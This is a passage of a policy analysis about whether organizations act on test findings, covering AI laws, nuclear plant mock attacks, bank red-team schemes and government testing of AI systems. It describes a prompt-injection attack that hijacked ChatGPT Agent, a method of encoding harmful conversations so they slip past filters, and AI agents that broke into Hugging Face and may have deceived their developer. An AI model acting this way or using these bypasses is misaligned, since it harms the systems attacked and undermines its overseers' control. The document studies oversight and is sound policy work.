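California's SB 53 is the main American law already in force that requires developers to report on their own tests. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

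The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the developer writes the standard. A company that promises a demanding test and skips it breaks the law, but it could have complied by promising an easy test and running it, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The computing threshold also misses any model that becomes as dangerous as those above it with less training.

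The law covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risk that such a model will escape oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The duty to report incidents is narrower, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. The breach might still qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but a lawyer could argue either side.

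New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. The legislature's first version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban, so neither state requires a model to pass a test before release.

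Congress could override both laws. A bipartisan draft released in June 2026 would have temporarily displaced some state AI rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but Duball described Congress as still deadlocked at the end of September.

### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute reviews models before release only when developers let it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, correcting a newspaper report that Britain had an approval system, wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that developers cooperate because they find the reviews useful. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the institute still cannot block a release.

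It does publish bad news, including the Mythos 5 attack during one of its own tests. When it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest simulated network, the public could already use both models. The report let customers and other governments judge the danger for themselves, but OpenAI decided whether to change the models.

The institute's lack of power may help it get access, because a developer would probably be less willing to hand over an unfinished model and disclose its known weaknesses to an office that could ban the model. But the institute cannot require developers to take part, and those with the most to hide have the best reason to stay away.

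### The European Union's rules

The European Union has the strongest standing powers of the four governments. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The law presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so there has been little time to see how it responds to a bad result.

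The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's penalty for one violation.

The rules are weakest for models that a company never releases. The Act applies when a developer puts a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may therefore not reach the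 internal model behind most of that breach.

That reading is probably right for the internal model, but other models were involved in the breach, and the exemption may not cover those OpenAI was preparing to sell. A research exemption is reasonable while an experiment stays in the laboratory, but much harder to defend once it reaches another company's servers.

### How well Zegart's causes fit

Zegart blamed the intelligence agencies' failure to adapt on their routines, politicians' incentives and fragmented authority. Routines explain little of the American record on AI, because the testing center has hardly had time to form any. Unlike the agencies Zegart studied, which changed too little, it has changed its name twice and reportedly lost two leaders in a few months. Her distinction between change and adaptation still applies, because a new name and a new chain of command do not make anyone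 more likely to fix the problems that tests find.

The evidence for politicians' incentives is stronger. Trump canceled an order because it might slow the industry, then signed one with a review a third as long. But within days of a worrying test, he also approved a costly intervention against a leading American company, which a theory of neglect would not predict. Officials may respond quickly to a frightening result from a company they already distrust while putting little effort into a permanent system that voters will never notice. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a similar pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Budd's and Khanna's letters also show that some politicians see an advantage in asking for test results, although writing a letter takes little effort.

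Authority in Washington is fragmented. The June order puts three departments jointly in charge of the framework and has them consult at least three other offices, and the Congressional Research Service found their roles and funding unclear. This did not slow the restrictions on Anthropic, because the Commerce Department could act alone under a law written for other purposes. When several agencies hold partial powers, a single agency can improvise fairly easily, even though building a common system is hard.

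Britain is a better test of whether fragmentation is the main obstacle, because a single government institute does the testing. The institute finds serious weaknesses and publishes them, but developers are free to ignore its findings. Uniting the American agencies would leave the United States in the same position unless Congress also gave someone the power to make developers fix the weaknesses. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that an administration cannot create a mandatory licensing system without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

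## When findings are acted on

Investigators documented the best-known cases of ignored findings thoroughly because disasters followed. They had little reason to collect the FAA's test records, NASA's O-ring reviews or the CIA's records on Khalid al-Mihdhar until people had died. There is no disaster to investigate when an organization fixes a weakness in time, or when it ignores one that no attacker ever uses.

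### What a sample of disasters leaves out

Suppose red teams report 1,000 serious weaknesses and organizations fix 900 of them. Attackers exploit five of the remaining 100, and an official inquiry into each attack finds that a warning was ignored. Someone who read only those five inquiries could conclude that organizations almost always ignore their red teams, even though these organizations fixed 90% of the reported weaknesses.

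The same sample can mislead people about causes. Suppose 1,000 organizations each leave a serious weakness open. Ten suffer a disaster, and investigators find normalization of deviance in nine of them. That is evidence that it contributes to disasters only if it was less common among the 990 organizations that nobody investigated.

| Share of the 990 that had also normalized the weakness | Disaster rate with normalization | Disaster rate without it |
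|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 0.14% |

If 90% of all organizations normalize a weakness, normalization has no connection with disaster. If 30% do, their risk is about 20 times that of other organizations. Investigators who study only the ten disasters would find normalization in nine of them either way.

Researchers can't learn why organizations ignored some findings without also studying findings that organizations fixed. To judge how often ignoring a finding was a reasonable bet, they also need cases where ignoring one did no harm.

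The evidence on normalization of deviance is the most skewed toward failures, because the shuttle histories come from two disasters and nobody has traced every fault that NASA accepted without harm. The experiments on near misses avoid this bias, since the researchers decided who would see a near miss. The evidence on realism objections is also fairly good, because neither GAO's audit of weapons nor the 2015 airport tests followed an attack. On cost, Healy and Malhotra's study covered thousands of counties, but the company cases mostly became public because something had gone wrong.

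Whether an attack on a tester becomes known depends more on conflict than on disaster. A tester whose manager welcomes the findings has no reason to go to the press. Zegart counted both successes and failures among the recommendations she traced, but she chose the CIA and FBI because of September 11, and an agency that never suffered a surprise attack might also have ignored 79% of its advice.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

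The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, can order a plant to make changes or shut down. It tests plants' guards in "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) read all 80 reports from the program's first version (1991 to 2001), so its 2003 audit covers the plants that passed as well as those that failed.

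In 29 of the 80 tests, or 36%, the guards failed to defeat the attackers at least once. Plants had up to 12 months' notice, and at least 45 of them gave their guards extra training or added guards, barriers or defensive positions. A plant could send any extra guards home after its test. Of the 45 plants, 22% failed, compared with 54% of the other 35. The effect of preparing is uncertain, though, because an NRC official told GAO that plants used more guards than their security plans called for in 52 of the first 55 tests, so many of the 35 were probably better defended than usual too.

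The official in charge of the program said that the NRC had also left out some of the abilities attackers were supposed to have, because too many defeats might have ended the program. That fear was realistic. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, and that the NRC canceled the program that summer under industry pressure. David Orrik, who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and other staff endorsed it. Managers refused to reverse the decision until the dissenters went to the press. Lyman admired Orrik and works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry. Still, the case shows that a tester's complaint can succeed without a disaster to prompt action.

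When a test revealed a severe weakness, the plant had to put temporary protection in place until it made a permanent repair. The NRC took an average of 98 days to issue its report and then gave plants an average of 51 days to make the repair, so permanent repairs were due nearly five months after the test. GAO did not measure how many plants met the deadline.

Temporary protection can remove most of the danger from a slow repair. If a repair takes 150 days and extra guards, posted from the first day, remove 80% of the added risk, the plant bears the same added risk as it would in 30 unprotected days. The guards also give the owner a reason to finish the repair quickly, because they cost money every day.

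The NRC was less careful with problems found in its annual inspections. In 2000 and 2001 it classified all 72 security violations as "non-cited," including one in which a guard slept on duty for more than half an hour. It considered a non-cited violation closed once the plant had entered it in its own repair plan, and inspectors did not routinely check the repair.

In 2005, Congress required mock attacks at each nuclear plant at least once every three years. The NRC had already restarted them with laser equipment and better-trained attackers. NRC officials told GAO, for a 2006 audit, that inspectors did not leave a site until the plant had corrected a problem or put enough temporary protection in place.

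GAO's staff watched one nuclear plant act on its test results. Mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though trouble with the laser equipment made the results partly uncertain. The NRC required more security equipment immediately, and its inspectors stayed until it was in place. Over the next six months, the owner reported spending another $37 million. It raised the guards' armored posts, demolished buildings that could hide attackers and put more guards near vital equipment. GAO then watched the plant pass a second test. The work cost far more than the repairs that many of the managers in the famous cases declined.

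The results have stayed good. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025: 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises. But the NRC rated every one of those ineffective exercises as a finding of "very low" significance, which means the regulator doesn't have to take further action once the plant has corrected the problem.

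The NRC does not publish the share of findings that plants have fixed and passed on a retest. The NRC (2026) told Congress in June that it makes sure plants keep temporary protection in place until they correct the problem. The closest available substitute is the agency's report for 2017, which concluded that all plants had taken corrective action, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NRC releases unclassified report on nuclear security inspections in 2017*. Corrective action is weaker evidence than a passed retest, because it does not show that the correction worked.

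The independent tests may soon end. In April 2026 the commissioners decided in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) that after the current three-year cycle, each plant should conduct a single exercise itself, with the agency only observing. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC's staff had proposed giving plants a larger role in designing the scenarios, but the commissioners went further. The commissioners want less regulatory burden and told the staff to respond promptly if performance declines.

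Spending less on testing plants that nearly always pass is reasonable, but they may pass because they expect a demanding test. A decline will also be harder to detect once plants run the exercises themselves. From 2001 through mid-2003, the operators of 104 reactors reported no security problems in their self-assessments, although they had to report only the most serious ones. The NRC could save money and keep an independent check by continuing to run its own mock attacks at a random sample of plants.

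### Banks that must plan their repairs

British financial regulators use a scheme called CBEST to test major banks, insurers and the firms that run payment and trading systems. Outside specialists choose attackers and scenarios that would be plausible and severe for the firm, and a red team then imitates them on the firm's live systems. A manager will find it harder to call the result unrealistic after taking part in a process that decided in advance what a realistic attacker would do.

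The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarizes 13 of these tests. The red teams used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per firm. Many relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software, passwords in spreadsheets and help desks that did not check who was calling. The Bank warned that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, so similar weaknesses return.

After a test, the firm writes a repair plan. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* describes these plans, which firms agree with supervisors, as their main way to address weaknesses. The Bank also advises firms to decide early how they will measure whether a finding is closed, and to check that the repair has reduced the risk. Each finding therefore has an owner and a reader outside the firm, which the FAA red team's findings lacked.

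The European Union has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities adapt. In some countries, these authorities keep supervisors out of the test. TIBER-EU's *Closure phase* recommends that these supervisors work with the firm on its repairs afterwards.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms. They must test live systems at least every three years, according to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives a firm eight weeks after the authority's notice to submit a repair plan, according to the text in Springlex's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025). The plan must cover every finding, with the proposed repair, its priority and an expected completion date.

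The eight-week deadline applies only to the repair plan, so a bank could meet it and still leave a serious weakness open for a year, whereas a nuclear plant has to cover a weakness immediately. The difference is partly reasonable, since a bank may have dozens of findings and a hasty change to a payment system can cause an outage.

No authority appears to publish closure rates for CBEST, TIBER-EU or DORA. It is too early to do so for DORA, because a firm tested in 2025 may not face its next test until 2028. CBEST has run for more than a decade, so British regulators could probably calculate how many findings from one test reappear in the next. They could publish the total without naming any bank or describing any weakness.

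### Government tests of AI systems in 2025

In 2025, American and British government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies fixed many of them without any law requiring it.

The fastest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the US Commerce Department's testing center found two conventional software flaws in it. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the testers' report.

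CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early doubt to OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's own account attributes it to the testers and is probably right, since it describes their work in detail. If so, the testers almost discounted their own finding, and only further attempts showed that it was serious.

The one-day fix blocked a particular route into the product, but it did not solve prompt injection.

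Britain's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May to August 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. The two teams met about once a week. In each round, the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some of these reports led to product changes, some to better enforcement and some to more training for its filters, but it does not say how many of the weaknesses it fixed.

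OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of its internal monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, advantages that no ordinary attacker would have. OpenAI had agreed to this access beforehand because it made testing more efficient, and it treated the difference as a limit on what the results proved rather than a reason to dismiss them. By the end, an attacker developing a method that beat all the safeguards would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

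Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a way to encode harmful conversations so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that code. It was still working on at least one other finding, a successful attack that the testers' automated system had recently produced. The paper doesn't say how long any repair took.

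These accounts have the opposite selection problem from the disaster inquiries, because the companies chose which findings to publicize. NIST confirmed that the work had led to concrete improvements but did not list findings that remained open. Many of the repairs were to software the company controlled, and one took a day, so they offer little evidence of what a developer would do if a repair delayed a major release. Moonshot's and Anthropic's costly decisions in late 2026 don't provide that evidence either, since neither company presented its decision as a response to a particular finding.

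The 2025 tests show that AI developers can act quickly when testers and engineers share the evidence. When GAO tested covertly the following year, Anthropic complained that it could not verify the result. It could hardly have made that complaint in 2025, when the testers showed the companies each attack. Covert tests are better for learning what an ordinary user can get past the safeguards, so a government could test covertly first and then give the developer the full record.

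### Shared flaw reports and root causes

The 2025 arrangements covered two companies and two government bodies. That year, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a broader system. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form, so that a company can reproduce the problem and judge its importance. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every developer it may concern.

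Sharing findings matters because an attack on one model may work on others, as the common techniques in GAO's covert tests suggest. If a researcher reports such an attack to only one company, the others can remain vulnerable without knowing it.

Developers have adopted parts of this separately. Under its *CVE Assignment Policy*, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of conventional security flaws within three business days. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other flaws in model behavior, which OpenAI handles through other channels. A researcher who finds an attack that combines both kinds of flaw, as the American testers did, may not know where to report it.

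A shared system's database of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for thieves, and easier reporting would bring in more worthless reports. No trial has shown that such a system would lead developers to fix more flaws. The strongest argument for it is that companies can't repair flaws they don't know about.

METR has proposed that companies investigate why their models misbehave rather than only block the latest example. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the plan. Companies would log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and outside researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already described 44 such incidents at major developers in a report published in May 2026.

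Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it. To do this, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. They might also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

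METR's work on the Hugging Face breach fell well short of this. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI, unpaid. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, with most attention on the last week. It excluded earlier episodes during training and OpenAI's repairs, the two subjects most relevant to whether the problem would return. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the researchers' account, praised their work but blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the airlines and the FAA.

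Even a thorough investigation does not guarantee a lasting fix. The Rogers Commission had broad access and explained the Challenger disaster well, but NASA still came to accept foam strikes. An investigation at an AI developer would probably need a follow-up in which outsiders try to reproduce the misbehavior in later models.

### Remedies for each explanation

No one appears to have compared closure rates between similar organizations with and without any of these remedies, so the ratings below are based on case histories and on experiments about the causes.

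| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it implies | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Each harmless failure makes the next one easier to accept | Set the pass mark before the test, and loosen it only on evidence that could have gone the other way | Weak: experiments support the cause, but nobody has tested the remedy |
| Realism objection | Managers fault the method of a failed test but would have accepted it for a pass | Agree on the attacker's skill and access beforehand, and rerun the test if doubts remain | Moderate: experiments show the double standard, and CBEST and the 2025 AI tests used versions of the remedy, but without a comparison group |
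| Fixes that cost money and show no benefit | Organizations make cheap repairs quickly and postpone expensive ones unless delay also costs them something | Require temporary protection at once, and make whoever decides bear more of the possible loss | Moderate: one nuclear plant spent $37 million and passed its retest, but there are no published closure rates |
| Attacks on the people who report | After a punishment, colleagues report less and managers believe less | Protect people who report, and keep the assessment of a finding separate from any discipline | Weak: experiments show that people dislike messengers, but not that protection leads to more repairs |
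| Agencies that cannot change | Accepted findings stay open when nobody has both the duty and the power to fix them | Give one office the power to follow each finding through to a retest | Moderate: nuclear plants now rarely fail, but their defenses and the tests changed at the same time |
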